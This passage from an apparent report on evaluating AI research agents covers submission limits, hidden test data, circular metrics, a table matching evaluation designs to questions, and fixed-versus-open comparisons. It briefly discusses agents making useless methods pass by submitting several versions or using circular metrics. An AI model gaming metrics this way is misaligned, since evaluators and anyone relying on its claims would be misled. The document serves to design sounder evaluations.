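These numbers assume that the agent submits each method only once. If it could submit five versions of each, with independent results, about 18 of the 80 useless methods would pass, as would nearly all the working ones. Only about 53% of the published claims would then be true. Bespoke Labs similarly criticizes existing research benchmarks, saying they may fail to separate real progress from overfitting to validation scores. The evaluator should therefore limit the number of submissions or use new test data for each one.

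A check on hidden data tests only the claim the agent submits. If the metric is circular, the method will pass on hidden data as easily as on the agent's own. Someone who understands the question still has to approve the metric, preferably before the agent has results, and the evaluator has to tune the baseline.

### Matching the design to the question

The best design depends on what the evaluator wants to know about the agent.

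| Question about ability | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| Can it improve a known score? | Fixed data, metric and baseline, with a hidden final test |
| Can it invent a method as good as a human one? | Supplied baselines and a withheld recent method |
| Can it tell whether its own work is improving? | Its own measures of progress, followed by a hidden test |
| Can it choose convincing evidence for a new question? | An open question, expert review and access to the logs |
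| Can people rely on its claims without checking each one? | An open question and a final check, with a count of the claims that fail |

Comparisons between agent and human results are safest in the first two rows. Even there, they cover only the kind of work tested, and METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* acknowledges that its tasks have clearer objectives and shorter feedback loops than real research engineering.

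In the third row, the evaluator can't tell from the final score alone whether an agent did badly because it had no good ideas or because its own measurements led it to submit the wrong version. The evaluator can find out by running the hidden test on every version the agent saved. If the best saved version scores 0.60 and the agent submitted one that scores 0.50, poor measurement lowered its score by 0.10. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates this loss somewhat, so the evaluator should retest the best version on new data.

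For the fourth row, *FrontierPhysics*, the physics benchmark mentioned above, offers a way to depend less on reviewers' taste. The agent largely decides how to do the research, but along with a paper it must deliver numerical results that the evaluators can check. This works when a question has a checkable answer that doesn't reveal how to reach it. It is less suited to questions like whether personas have separable traits, where people disagree about what would count as an answer.

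An evaluator with enough resources could test an agent on the same questions in two versions, a fixed one that supplies the metric, data and baseline, and an open one that leaves the agent to choose them. If the agent finds a real improvement on 10 of 20 questions in the fixed version and 4 of 20 in the open one, the difference is a rough measure of how much its own choices hurt its results. Each version needs several runs, since ResearchGym's results show that an agent can fail 14 times and then beat the human method. The agent also has to start each run with no memory of earlier ones, because the fixed version would show it which choices to make in the open one.
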